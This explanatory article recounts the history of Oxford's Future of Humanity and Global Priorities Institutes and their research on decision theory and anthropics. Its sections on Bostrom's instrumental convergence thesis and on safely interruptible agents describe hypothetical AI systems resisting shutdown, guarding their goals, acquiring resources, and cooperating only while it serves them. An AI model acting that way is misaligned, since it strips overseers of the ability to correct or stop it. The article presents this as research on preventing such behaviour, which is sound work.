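# The closure of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Global Priorities Institute, and what became of their work on decision theory

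## The two institutes and the questions they studied

The University of Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) on 16 April 2024, nineteen years after the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it. The Global Priorities Institute (GPI), which opened in 2018, closed at the end of July 2025. Both belonged to Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, and both employed researchers to work on decision theory, reasoning about one's own existence and the theory of agents, among other subjects. Former staff and the University give different accounts of why FHI closed, and there is very little on the public record about why GPI did.

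### Decision theory, agents and anthropics

Decision theory is the study of what it is rational to choose, given what one believes and values. The standard measure of an act is its expected utility, which is calculated by multiplying the value (utility) of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. A lottery ticket with a one in ten chance of paying £50, and nothing otherwise, has an expected value of £5, so a buyer who values money in strict proportion to the amount should pay up to £5 for it. Utility need not be proportional to money. Most people would get less out of a second million than out of the first, so a decision theorist assigns the second million less utility.

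Expected utility theory has problems in extreme cases. If there is no limit to how good an outcome can be, a one-in-a-trillion chance of a good enough outcome has a higher expected utility than a certain, modest gain. The view that such a long shot can be the better choice is called fanaticism, and it became one of GPI's main subjects.

Decision theorists also disagree about which probabilities belong in the sum. The usual example is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A player is shown an open box holding £1,000 and an opaque box holding either £1,000,000 or nothing, and may take the opaque box alone or take both. Earlier, a predictor who is right 99% of the time, whichever way people choose, predicted the player's choice. The predictor put £1,000,000 in the opaque box if the prediction was that the player would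 take only that box, and left it empty if the prediction was that the player would take both. The contents are fixed before the player chooses.

An evidential decision theorist counts what an act would cause and also what the act is evidence for. Choosing the opaque box alone is very good evidence that the million is in it, and choosing both is very good evidence that it is not. The expected sums are:

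- Opaque box only: 0.99 × £1,000,000 + 0.01 × £0 = £990,000
- Both boxes: 0.99 × £1,000 + 0.01 × £1,001,000 = £11,000

By this calculation, the player should leave the £1,000. The argument works even if the predictor is barely better than a coin toss. With these amounts, taking one box has the higher expected payoff as long as the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%.

Causal decision theorists reject this calculation because they count only what an act would cause. The million is already in the opaque box or it isn't, and nothing the player does now can change the probability *p* that it is there. Taking only the opaque box is therefore worth *p* × £1,000,000, and taking both boxes is worth £1,000 more, whatever the value of *p*. A friend who could see into the opaque box would advise taking both whether or not the million was there.

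Evidential theorists reply that people who take one box mostly leave with a million, while people who take both mostly leave with a thousand. Causal theorists answer that the predictor rewards a certain kind of person, and that someone who finds the opaque box empty could not have won the million by choosing differently. They also offer a counterexample to the evidential rule. Suppose a gene causes both a liking for tea and heart disease, while tea itself does no harm. Giving up tea would be good news about one's genes, so the evidential rule seems to favour it, even though it would do nothing for one's heart. Some evidential theorists reply that a person who notices her craving for tea already has the bad news, so drinking the tea adds nothing to it. Philosophers still disagree about whether the good news an act gives is a reason to do it when the act doesn't cause the good outcome.

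The player in these puzzles is an agent, which means anything, human or artificial, that one can describe as choosing actions to pursue goals. A chess program is an agent in this sense, and calling it one does not imply that it is conscious.

Anthropics is the study of how to reason from the fact that one exists, or exists at a certain place and time. In a simple thought experiment, someone tosses a fair coin out of sight and creates one person if it lands heads or a hundred people if it lands tails, each alone in an identical room. You wake up in such a room. How likely is it that the coin landed tails? One answer is a half, because the coin was fair and somebody was going to wake up either way. Another is 100/101, because a hundred times as many people find themselves in your position after tails as after heads. Both answers are arithmetically sound, but they rest on different views of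 whether one's own existence is evidence. The choice between such views affects what a species can infer from having survived so far. Bostrom was working on these effects before he founded the Future of Humanity Institute. Anders Sandberg, one of the institute's first researchers, writes in his history *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024) that the underlying problem is one of bias, because an observer's existence can skew what that observer sees and predicts.

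These questions matter particularly to researchers who study advanced AI. A developer can copy a program, read its code and test it before release, so a software agent could realistically face a predictor like Newcomb's. A more general argument rests on a proof by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in the 1940s that an agent whose preferences meet a few conditions will choose as if it were maximising expected utility. Among other things, the agent must be able to rank any two options and must never rank options in a circle. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little for each swap and end up with the option it started with and less money. If developers or competitors eliminate agents with such weaknesses, expected utility theory might describe machines that nobody has built yet.

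That condition is far from certain, and people in the field dispute it. The theorem concerns idealised agents with complete and stable preferences. A trained neural network may not have such preferences, and a system can avoid the bad trades it actually meets without being coherent across every imaginable trade. The theorem therefore provides a hypothesis about real systems that researchers still have to test.

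### How an institute sits inside an Oxford faculty

FHI and GPI each had their own name, director and donors, but the University employed their staff, and donors' money had to pass through it. Central administrators handle such money in bulk, and in 2021/22 the University accepted research awards worth over £800 million, according to a University job notice for its research office. Departments also have a say. In one medical department, University guidance requires some applicants to get permission from their head of department or division before they submit a proposal. Sandberg reports that after a funder and the University had both approved one small grant, getting it into FHI's account within the Faculty took 308 emails, which staff jokingly made into a unit called the "Oxford".

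The Faculty also influenced appointments. When Sandberg applied to FHI, he had to explain neuroscience to Faculty staff, according to the journalist Tom Ough in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*. New recruits had to fit the University's pay structure, regardless of the donor's wealth. Sandberg said the arrangement made it nearly impossible to appoint senior people from outside philosophy, although FHI wanted computer scientists and mathematicians. From 2020, the Faculty went further and stopped FHI from hiring or raising money.

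Most people in such institutes hold fixed-term posts. The University of Oxford's *Contract type* guidance reserves permanent contracts for posts that the University funds from its general income and that a department considers essential to its plans. If outside funding is likely to continue for the foreseeable future, a department may offer an open-ended contract, though not to academic staff. Research that depends on a time-limited grant normally justifies a fixed-term contract lasting as long as the grant. After four years of continuous service, a further fixed-term contract without an objective reason may legally count as an indefinite one. Across all subjects, 87% of Oxford's research staff were on fixed-term contracts in July 2017, according to an internal report cited in *Revealed*, an article in the student newspaper Cherwell.

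FHI's leaders saw an advantage in short contracts. Sandberg writes that dismissing anyone within the University is "basically impossible", so contracts of two or three years let the institute take a chance on unusual people and part with those who did not fit. He guesses that FHI offered extensions to about 30% of the people it hired. In return, FHI gave its researchers time by requiring no teaching, and Bostrom told Ough that he wanted them to have as few distractions as possible.

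A permanent lectureship (Oxford now calls the grade "associate professor") is a very different job. The University of Oxford's *Job Description and Selection Criteria* for a philosophy post at Exeter College, starting in September 2025, requires 192 hours of tutorials a year, or eight hours in each week of term, and up to 16 lectures or classes. The holder also supervises graduate students, sets and marks examinations, interviews applicants and helps to run the college, which employs the holder jointly with the Faculty. The appointment becomes permanent after a review in the first five years, which the vast majority pass. About 60 of the Faculty's 150 or more members hold permanent posts in the Faculty or the colleges.

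Permanent lectureships and institute posts expose a line of research to different risks. A permanent lecturer can work on Newcomb's problem until retirement without a donor's approval. But faculties give heavy weight to teaching needs when they hire. Applicants for the Exeter post had to show that they could teach first-year students at least two of logic, general philosophy and moral philosophy. A faculty also need not replace a decision theorist with another one. An institute can let half a dozen people spend whole days on a single question, but if the grant runs out or the host faculty withdraws its consent, they may all lose their posts within months of one another.

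### The founding of FHI and GPI

FHI began with a gift from James Martin, an IT entrepreneur who had turned to writing and making films about the future. In 2005 he gave Oxford more than £70 million, then the largest donation in its history, and a small part of it funded Bostrom's institute, at first for three years. Sandberg puts FHI's initial funding from Martin's new school at Oxford at £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012, including extensions, which was enough in the early years for three salaried researchers besides the director. On the first version of its website, in October 2005, the institute said it aimed to become "humanity's best effort at understanding and evaluating its own long-term prospects". Bostrom recruited from philosophy, computer science, mathematics and economics. The early projects dealt largely with the ethics of enhancing human abilities, and the focus later moved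 to global catastrophes and artificial intelligence. Decision theory was a smaller part of the institute's work. Sandberg's history gives about three of its roughly seventy pages to "Applied Epistemology, Rationality and Decision-theory", although it returns to anthropic reasoning in its account of extinction risk.

GPI had a narrower brief and a more conventional academic structure. An entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources), dates its founding to January 2018. The Faculty announced its opening that April in the University of Oxford's *Global Priorities Institute opens at Oxford* (2018). According to the forum entry, GPI started with £2 million from Open Philanthropy, a large philanthropic funder that also supported FHI and was renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025, and another £2 million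 pledged by two private donors. The University of Oxford's *New Global Priorities Institute opens* identifies the donors as the financier Luke Ding, who committed over £1 million, and the investor Shamil Chandaria, who committed £1 million. Ding's money secured several core academic posts, including those of the philosophers Hilary Greaves (the director), William MacAskill and Andreas Mogensen. Open Philanthropy's money paid for more temporary expenses. Its *Global Priorities Institute* grant record, updated after it added money in August 2019, shows £2,410,953 over five years for three early-career "non-tenured" research fellows, two operations staff, a larger office, visitors and seminars.

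Greaves described GPI's mission as foundational research to help policymakers and donors use evidence and reason to set priorities that count everyone's good impartially. Its staff called the field global priorities research and worked on it in philosophy, economics and, later, psychology. They wanted other academics to take up the same questions, so they ran workshops, a summer fellowship for early-career researchers and a training programme for future doctoral students in economics, and they published in mainstream journals. Ough calls GPI "less zany than FHI and more academically legible". Decision theory was more prominent there than at FHI. The institute's final publication list includes 27 papers under decision theory and ethics, some of them by outside scholars who contributed to its working paper series.

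## FHI's work on anthropics and artificial agents, 2005 to 2020

Bostrom published a book on anthropics, *Anthropic Bias* (2002), before he founded FHI. In *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (2011), his colleague Stuart Armstrong started from philosophers' two main rules for reasoning from one's own existence. Both rules begin with the probabilities an outsider would give to each way the world might be.

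- Under the self-sampling assumption, an observer keeps those probabilities, and then reasons as if she were a random pick from the observers who exist in whichever world is real.
- Under the self-indication assumption, she reasons as if she were a random pick from all the observers who might exist, in any of the possible worlds. Worlds with more observers therefore become more probable.

In the earlier coin-toss example, self-sampling leaves tails at a half and self-indication makes it almost certain.

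### Sleeping Beauty

The standard test case is a puzzle called Sleeping Beauty, which the philosopher Adam Elga discussed in 2000. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her only on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that erases her memory of that day, and wake her again on Tuesday. When she wakes, she doesn't know which day it is. How likely should she think it is that the coin landed heads?

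With self-sampling, the probability of heads stays at 1/2, and Beauty splits the other 1/2 evenly between Monday after tails and Tuesday after tails, at 1/4 each. With self-indication, she considers three possible wakings: Monday after heads, Monday after tails and Tuesday after tails. An outsider would give each a 1/2 probability of happening, and Beauty can't tell them apart, so she gives each a probability of 1/3. Heads accounts for one of the three, so its probability is 1/3.

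Each answer has an awkward consequence. If Beauty says a half and is then told that it is Monday, she must raise her probability of heads to 2/3, because she had given 1/2 to Monday after heads and 1/4 to Monday after tails. Yet she would have woken on Monday either way. If she says a third, she has lowered her probability of heads from the half she gave it on Sunday, even though nothing unexpected has happened to her.

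Both assumptions have stranger consequences in cases about the whole universe. Self-sampling leads to the Doomsday argument. If trillions of people are still to be born, a random pick from everyone who ever lives is unlikely to be someone born as early as people alive today. A person who reasons this way will expect humanity to die out sooner than the physical evidence suggests. Self-indication cancels this effect but has its own problem, which Bostrom illustrated with a "presumptuous philosopher". Physicists are about to test two theories that look equally good. One implies a universe with a trillion observers, and the other implies a trillion trillion trillion. The philosopher tells them the test is unnecessary, because he is far more likely to exist in the larger universe. He will bet on it at a trillion trillion to one, and will keep betting on it despite strong experimental evidence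 against it.

Self-sampling also requires choosing a reference class, the set of observers who count. If Beauty counts many people outside the experiment, her answers move towards those of self-indication, and it is not obvious whom she should include.

### Armstrong's anthropic decision theory

Armstrong argued that the usual ways of settling a dispute about probability fail here. If the experimenters repeat the procedure a thousand times, the coin lands heads in about half of the runs, but only about a third of the roughly 1,500 wakings occur in those runs. Both frequencies are correct, so neither camp can use them to refute the other.

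Nor would the right probability be enough to tell Beauty how to act. Suppose that each time she wakes, the experimenters offer her a coupon that costs £*x* and pays £1 if the coin landed tails. Beauty can be sure that she would make the same choice on both days. If she follows evidential decision theory, she takes this into account and reckons with two coupons after tails. If she follows causal decision theory, she reckons only with the coupon in front of her, because today's choice does not cause the choice on the other day. For a Beauty who wants as much money as possible in total, the highest acceptable price depends on both her belief and her decision rule:

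| Belief | Causal | Evidential |
|---|---|---|
| Self-sampling (heads 1/2) | 50p | 67p |
| Self-indication (heads 1/3) | 67p | 80p |

Someone who saw Beauty stop buying at 67p could not tell whether she was a causal theorist who gave heads a probability of a third or an evidential theorist who gave it a half. Researchers still study these pairings of decision theories with rules for forming beliefs. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) combines causal decision theory with rules for forming beliefs about both the state of the world and an agent's future actions.

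Armstrong proposed leaving out the disputed probabilities and asking what Beauty should do. He used only the coin's ordinary probability of a half, the fact that the waking Beauties make the same decision, and what Beauty values. He treated the Monday and Tuesday Beauties as two copies of one agent and asked what plan Beauty would choose on Sunday for both.

If she cares about the copies' total winnings, heads costs her one coupon, and tails brings her the profit on two:

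½ × (−*x*) + ½ × 2(1 − *x*) = 1 − 1.5*x*

The result is positive when *x* is below 2/3, so her copies should buy for anything under about 67p. If she cares about the average winnings of the copies who exist, the second coupon adds nothing to the average:

½ × (−*x*) + ½ × (1 − *x*) = ½ − *x*

Now they should buy only below 50p. So a Beauty who values the total bets as if the probability of heads were a third, and one who values the average bets as if it were a half, though they agree about every fact in the experiment.

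Selfish copies are harder to deal with, because it is unclear what selfishness means for someone with an exact duplicate. Armstrong imagined two agents, Sleeping Beauty and Snow White, who are identical except for their names. If the coin lands tails, both are created. If it lands heads, only one is created, with equal chances of it being either. A Beauty who cares only about the physical individual called Sleeping Beauty gains and loses nothing if Snow White exists alone. Her expected gain is ¼ × (−*x*) + ¼ × 0 + ½ × (1 − *x*), which is positive when *x* is below 67p. A Beauty who identifies with whichever psychologically identical person exists after heads also counts Snow White's loss, so she would pay only up to 50p.

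Armstrong assumed that an agent can commit her later selves to a decision, as long as they remember it and share her preferences, so Beauty on Monday should carry out the plan she made on Sunday. People make such commitments when they put money in escrow or make a public promise. If the experimenters create the copies from nothing, nobody existed beforehand to make a plan. For that case he added the principle that a problem's history makes no difference if the agents, choices, outcomes and probabilities are the same. Selfish copies don't share preferences, so they need a further principle, that agents should decide alike in any two situations where the same joint decisions are possible and lead to the same pay-offs. He conceded that a causal decision theorist could object to this last principle because it seems to rely implicitly on evidential reasoning.

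The full theory extends the method to agents who are not identical. Armstrong calls a belief about how two agents' decisions are related a "self-confirming linking" if it comes true whenever both agents hold it. Two identical players who both believe they will choose alike will do so. If both believe they will choose differently, they will be wrong, because they will reason from that belief in the same way and still choose alike. An agent who follows anthropic decision theory adopts self-confirming linkings with anyone who would do the same, then maximises expected utility using ordinary probabilities. Armstrong presents this as the anthropic version of the more general updateless decision theory.

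Armstrong then returned to the two paradoxes. If the smaller universe contains one presumptuous philosopher and the larger one a trillion trillion, a philosopher who cares about the total winnings of all his copies should accept the enormous odds, because every copy in the larger universe wins the same bet. Armstrong says a selfish philosopher will bet at even odds. By his own analysis of Sleeping Beauty, however, this is true only of a psychologically selfish philosopher, and a physically selfish one would also accept the enormous odds.

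To analyse the Doomsday argument, Armstrong compared two coupons that each pay £1, one if humanity survives and the other if an unrelated, equally probable event occurs. A person who values average welfare prefers the unrelated coupon, because a pound raises the average less when there are more people. If survival would double the number of people who ever live, and each event has a probability of a half, the unrelated coupon is worth one and a half times as much to her. She seems to expect doom, but her preference comes from her unusual way of adding up welfare, not from a belief that doom is more likely.

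These results show that people can bet differently on Beauty's coin without disagreeing about it, but not that the question about probability is meaningless. Armstrong gives no answer to someone who only wants to know how the coin landed. He also did not claim that his decision theory was ideal. It has no rule for sharing the gains when agents who differ agree to cooperate, a bargaining problem he set aside.

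### The anthropic shadow

Scientists often estimate the probability of an asteroid impact or supervolcanic eruption from how frequently such events happened in the past. In *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), the Belgrade astronomer Milan Ćirković and FHI's Sandberg and Bostrom argued that this method underestimates the danger.

Their simplest model has a single possible catastrophe, such as a supervolcanic eruption in the last million years. The probability that it happens is 0.5, and if it does, the probability that humans survive is 0.1. Out of 1,000 planets like Earth, about 500 have no eruption and still have people. The other 500 have an eruption, and people survive on only 50 of them. An eruption therefore appears in the geological record of 50 of the 550 inhabited planets, or about 9%, although its true probability was 50%, which is 5.5 times as high.

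If *P* is the probability of the catastrophe and *Q* the probability of surviving it, the share of survivors who find one in their past is *PQ* / (1 − *P* + *PQ*). This share falls further below *P* as the catastrophe becomes deadlier. For an event that nobody could survive, the share is zero however large *P* is, and Ćirković and colleagues concluded that the historical record then gives no grounds for confidence. For a given *Q*, the ratio of *P* to the share is largest when the event is rare, and it approaches ten when *Q* is 0.1.

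They expected the bias to affect estimates for any poorly understood hazard that could have wiped out humans or their ancestors and whose frequency scientists judge mainly from traces on Earth. Their examples were impacts, supervolcanoes, nearby exploding stars and extreme solar flares. The catalogue of known craters includes no very large recent ones, and they pointed out that nobody could ever find the crater of a 100-kilometre object that struck in the last million years. The Moon could in principle provide an independent check, but scientists cannot yet date enough of its craters precisely, and most of the large ones date from an exceptional bombardment about four billion years ago. They acknowledged that, for asteroids, searching the sky directly had become more important than counting craters.

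In September 2024, five months after FHI closed, GPI published a reply by Teruji Thomas, *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*. Thomas argued that the shadow is essentially irrelevant to estimating risk. He accepted the figure of 1/11 but rejected the conclusion. Ćirković and colleagues had calculated what survivors should expect to find in the record if they already knew the true probability, but real scientists have only the record and must estimate the probability from it.

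For example, suppose people have lived through eleven periods, each with the same unknown chance of an eruption, and find one eruption in the record. The chance of surviving an eruption is again 0.1. One hypothesis is that the chance of an eruption in each period is 1/11, which matches the record. Another is that it is 1/2.

- Survival through all eleven periods has a probability of about 39% if the chance is 1/11, and about 0.14% if it is 1/2. This favours the lower figure by about 281 to 1.
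- Given survival, finding exactly one eruption has a probability of about 10% if the chance is 1/11, and about 39% if it is 1/2. This favours the higher figure by about 3.9 to 1.

Together, the two pieces of evidence favour 1/11 by about 72 to 1, exactly the same ratio as for an ordinary coin that lands heads once in eleven tosses, where nobody's life is at stake. The chance of surviving an eruption does not affect the comparison, because once the number of eruptions is known, the probability of living through all of them is the same on both hypotheses. According to Thomas, believers in the shadow attend to the second piece of evidence and neglect the first.

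The idea of a shadow is appealing because it resembles familiar cases of biased sampling. A researcher who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet learns nothing about the diet from finding that none has had a fatal heart attack. If he had instead picked ten young people on the diet at random and all of them had reached 100, he would have learned a good deal about it. No centenarian in either group could have had a fatal heart attack, but only in the second group is it informative that they reached 100. Thomas holds that humanity's survival is informative in the same way.

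Thomas also asked whether it matters that the people studying the record could not have existed if there had been a fatal eruption. He imagined Jill, a Martian who was never in danger and who studies Earth's history. Jill can clearly treat Earth's long survival as evidence that fatal eruptions are rare. Jack, on Earth, knows everything about the planet's history that she does. The only relevant difference is that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill, and Thomas saw no reason why that should be evidence about how often eruptions occur.

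He acknowledged that one of his assumptions is open to dispute. He assumed that someone who knows her place in the world should match her confidence to the known chances, so that a 30% chance of an eruption calls for 30% confidence in one. Some theories of anthropic reasoning conflict with this when the outcome affects how many people will ever live, so anyone who accepts the Doomsday argument might still want to adjust the estimate. But the adjustment would apply equally to Jill and Jack, so it could not be a correction for the fact that the dead cannot observe anything.

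Thomas has the stronger argument on the main point. Ćirković and colleagues were right that survivors' records tend to contain fewer catastrophes than the true rate would produce, and a geologist who knew that rate from physics should expect this shortfall. But it does not follow that a geologist who estimates the rate from the record should multiply her estimate by 5.5. Her estimate may still be poor because the record is short, erosion has removed old craters, or conditions have changed.

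Thomas applied the same criticism to two other papers by FHI researchers and their co-authors. In 2005 Max Tegmark and Bostrom had studied disasters that would destroy whole regions of space. To avoid relying on Earth's survival, they reasoned from the date the planet formed, and concluded with 95% confidence that such disasters occur at least 2.5 billion years apart on average. Thomas counted survival as evidence and raised this minimum to 4.5 billion years. In 2019 Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall had estimated the natural extinction rate of humans. The species' survival for 200,000 years is a million times more likely if the annual risk is one in 100 million than if it is seven in 100,000. They worried that any species able to ask about its extinction risk must already have survived for a long time, and tested corrections for this. Thomas found that their original calculation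 needed no correction. When FHI closed, it listed all three papers among its key publications.

### Bostrom on intelligence and goals

While Armstrong was working on anthropics, Bostrom was writing about the goals that very capable machines might have. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) defended two claims that became central to later arguments about AI risk. One is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. For example, a superintelligent machine's only final goal could be to calculate the digits of pi.

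Many people doubt this because they expect a sufficiently intelligent being to work out what is morally right and act on it. Bostrom answered first with David Hume's view that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire. Even if Hume was wrong, Bostrom argued, an agent could have other desires strong enough to override its moral beliefs, or could be a superb planner without the faculty needed to grasp moral truths. He also used the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who has ordinary concern for his future, except that he never minds what will happen to him on a future Tuesday. Parfit considered such a man irrational, but Bostrom replied that he could still be excellent at making plans.

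The thesis depends heavily on Bostrom's definition of intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends, which leaves out any sensitivity to what is worth wanting. This definition makes the thesis easy to defend, but also modest. The thesis concerns which agents are possible, not which goals a particular method of building machines is likely to produce. It also has a few exceptions. A very simple mind might not have enough memory for complicated goals, and an intelligent agent that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Bostrom did think that a simple goal such as calculating pi would probably be easier to build in than human values.

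His other claim, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that agents with very different final goals are likely to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, because those are useful for almost any final goal. Stephen Omohundro had published a similar idea in 2008. Bostrom discussed five such intermediate goals: staying in existence, keeping one's final goals unchanged, improving one's own thinking, developing better technology and acquiring resources. A machine built to calculate pi has a reason to avoid being switched off, even if it doesn't value its own survival, because it would calculate fewer digits. It also has a reason to prevent anyone from changing its goal, because it might then stop calculating pi.

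Modest goals do not necessarily remove the problem. A machine with the goal of making exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then use more and more resources to check its count, if it had no better use for those resources and checking carried no penalty.

Bostrom noted exceptions to most of the five. An agent might change its own goals so that others would trust it to keep a bargain. An agent with access to good advice might have little use for more intelligence of its own. Another exception comes from decision theory: an evidential decision theorist who believes that similar agents exist elsewhere might adopt a goal that benefits them, because her choice would be evidence that they had done the same for her. He added that competition between several powerful agents could change the picture in ways nobody yet fully understood.

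The argument for convergence is strongest for an agent that has long-term goals, understands its situation and faces little opposition. Bostrom reasoned from what would help such an agent and did not study existing systems, so his argument does not show how closely real systems resemble it. He warned against relying on good behaviour that serves some other purpose. For example, a machine that cooperates with people because cooperation yields more digits of pi will stop cooperating once it expects to calculate more digits without them.

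### Safely interruptible agents

Armstrong and Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind studied a limited version of the question of whether designers can remove any reasons a machine may have to resist being switched off. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016) deals with reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can.

Their example is a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors, for a reward of 0.6, or fetch boxes from outside, for a reward of 1. Its owners want it to fetch boxes. But it rains half the time, and when it does, someone has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it earns no reward. Leaving aside how long each job takes, going outside earns an average of 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors. The owners' interventions have become part of the task the robot is learning.

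Orseau and Armstrong's solution was to model an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own behaviour. When a human presses the button, a substitute set of instructions controls the robot for a while. They call an agent safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions, it learns to act as well as it could if nobody were ever going to interrupt it again. More exactly, the value it loses compared with the best uninterrupted behaviour must shrink to zero over time. In a weaker version, only the average loss must shrink to zero.

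If the button worked every time from the start, the agent might never explore parts of its environment and so never learn what to do there. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let the button fail with some probability, which must shrink towards zero as the agent learns.

Whether a learning algorithm meets the definition depends on how it values an action. Q-learning, a standard method, adds the immediate reward to the discounted value of the best action available in the next step. Sarsa, a related method, uses the value of the action the agent actually takes next. Outside the warehouse, the best action is to carry a box, which is worth 1, so a robot using Q-learning keeps valuing trips outside at 1 even if the owners often shut it down there. A robot using Sarsa averages in the shutdowns, values the trips at 0.5 and stays indoors. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible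 under standard conditions and that Sarsa is not. They also found that a simple change fixes Sarsa. After an interruption, the update uses an action that the agent's own policy would have selected instead of the one humans imposed.

They then considered an idealised agent that no computer could run, but which can learn to act well in any deterministic environment that a computer could simulate. With two small changes, this agent meets the weaker definition. They offered it as a counterexample to the worry that a superintelligent agent would resist shutdown because shutdown lowers its expected reward. The result is compatible with Bostrom's convergence thesis, which is about many agents, not all. It shows that great learning ability does not by itself produce resistance, at least in an agent designed to ignore the prospect of interruption.

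The guarantee covers only what happens eventually, and it assumes that the designers gave the agent the right reward. In the proof for the idealised agent, the button works at step *t* with probability 1 − 1/log(*t* + 1), which is only about 93% after a million steps. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether this probability could rise faster, and whether every kind of algorithm, including methods that search directly for a good policy, could be made safe so easily. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which presents a set of small test environments, classes one such method, policy gradient, with Sarsa as not safely interruptible without modification, though a simple change sometimes helps. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extended the definition to multiple learners.

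Planned shutdowns raise a different difficulty. If the owners switch the robot off at two o'clock every morning, they want it to finish its task or put things down safely beforehand, but a robot that acts as if it will never be interrupted again won't prepare. Orseau and Armstrong thought this might need a completely different solution. GPI researchers later worked on the broader shutdown problem, which is how to design a capable agent that neither resists nor seeks shutdown.

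### How FHI worked

FHI's staff did not have to teach, and according to Ough, they came under less pressure over the years to publish in the usual academic forms. Niel Bowerman, FHI's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, told him that the Faculty valued well-cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". That difference later became a source of conflict with the Faculty.

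FHI's researchers had less freedom in the early years. Sandberg recalls that money was short and staff felt they had to write papers that other academics would recognise, sometimes on less relevant subjects, to pay the bills. Between November 2005 and July 2007 the institute produced 40 journal papers and 43 other articles and chapters. Though unusual, much of the work on anthropics and agents also went through ordinary academic channels. *Anthropic Shadow* appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* and *The Superintelligent Will* in *Minds and Machines*, and Orseau and Armstrong presented their results at a leading machine learning conference.

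The institute could change direction more easily than a teaching department. Bostrom began a book on existential risk in 2009, and its chapter on AI grew into *Superintelligence*, his 2014 bestseller. While he was writing it, a study group at FHI discussed the drafts and produced its own research papers, and the institute hired Armstrong and Daniel Dewey, in 2011 and 2012, as technical researchers on AI safety. Staff worked out ideas together in a central room lined with whiteboards. They also needed contacts outside philosophy, because the anthropic shadow paper required an astronomer and the work on interruptions required someone who could prove theorems about learning algorithms. Armstrong could return to a single problem for years, and was still revising his anthropic decision theory in September 2017.

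Sandberg compares the institute to a greenhouse. Its members looked for a neglected subject, showed that progress was possible, attracted other people to it and then moved on. AI safety followed this course and has its own heading in the list of key papers on FHI's closing page. The list has no heading for anthropics, places *Anthropic Shadow* under catastrophic risk and does not include Armstrong's decision theory.

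## How FHI was frozen and closed, 2018 to 2024

In 2018 FHI had more money than ever before. Open Philanthropy gave it £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018, and Sandberg says the donation behind the second grant was the largest the Faculty had ever received. The institute grew quickly. It opened the Research Scholars Programme, in which young researchers spent two years at FHI under the mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt, and began to fund doctoral students in subjects ranging from law to zoology. Just before the pandemic it had about 40 staff, as well as interns and visitors, and was running out of desk space.

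FHI never spent a large part of the 2018 grant. According to Sandberg, the Faculty had too few administrators to handle the hiring, and then stopped FHI from hiring at all.

### The freeze

In *The Misfit Prodigy*, a chapter of his book on people who try to prevent catastrophes, Ough (2025) reports that several former staff saw relations with the Faculty worsen after Chris Timpson became its chair in 2018. Timpson declined to comment, and Ough does not mention any decision of his that they objected to. The large grant and the new programmes arrived in the same year and must have made more work for the Faculty's administrators, so it is unclear from the dates alone whether the new chair or the growth caused the decline.

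Bostrom would not discuss individuals, but he told Ough that he wished he had "pulled the plug" on FHI himself in 2019 or 2020, when he saw new rules, limits and procedures that he thought were meant "to throw sand into the gears". In 2019 his staff held a brainstorming session on what might destroy the institute, putting their ideas in a shared document and voting on them. A participant told Ough that many people suggested some form of trouble with the administration, and that one specific suggestion was a hiring freeze.

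Jan Kulveit, an FHI researcher, met this kind of friction early in the pandemic. He led a project that forecast the course of Covid-19 during the first wave, and he wanted to expand it to produce medium-range forecasts for the whole world, which might have warned of a second wave. A philanthropic funder offered to pay. The University found the grant too difficult to accept, partly because Kulveit would have used it to hire outside software engineers, and the expansion never happened. Kulveit, who did not allege bad faith, told Ough that universities process grants on a different timescale from an epidemic's.

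Late in 2020, FHI lost the right to hire staff, take on research scholars or raise money. Sandberg attributes the freeze to the Faculty, as FHI did in its closing statement, while Ough attributes it to the University. Neither the Faculty nor the University has publicly explained it. The freeze came in the first year of the pandemic, when many universities cut back on hiring, but a general attempt to save money would not explain why FHI also had to stop fundraising.

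The ban on hiring probably did more harm than the ban on fundraising, because FHI still had plenty of money. Its staff were on short contracts, so people were always leaving. Sandberg guesses that FHI extended 30% of contracts. At that rate, a group of 40 people on three-year contracts would fall to 12 in three years if nobody was replaced. So the Faculty could shrink FHI a great deal without dismissing anyone. It sometimes relaxed the hiring ban after negotiation, but FHI also lost its largest team in 2021, when the AI governance researchers set up outside the University to escape the Faculty's restrictions.

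Cotton-Barratt resigned in August 2021. He wrote a letter to Bostrom and shared it with FHI's staff and some of its allies. Ough, who has read it, describes the tone as gentle and conciliatory. Cotton-Barratt praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but wrote that Bostrom delegated badly, was reluctant to put effort into communicating with staff, and had harmed the institute by putting his own research ahead of its relationship with the University. The letter eventually reached the Faculty. Ough says Cotton-Barratt did not send it there but does not say who did.

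Cotton-Barratt said in 2024 that he had hoped the letter would help FHI improve. Bostrom thought it was well meant but "a bit of a facepalm". He blamed the letter's circulation on the extreme openness of the effective altruism movement, and estimated that it set FHI back administratively by about a year.

By then, FHI's administration depended on a few people who worked very long hours. One of them, Tanya Singh, sometimes worked 22 hours a day. When she left in June 2022, FHI had as many staff as when she arrived in 2017. The Faculty sent a part-time administrator who covered a fraction of her hours. FHI also lost the ability to update its website that year.

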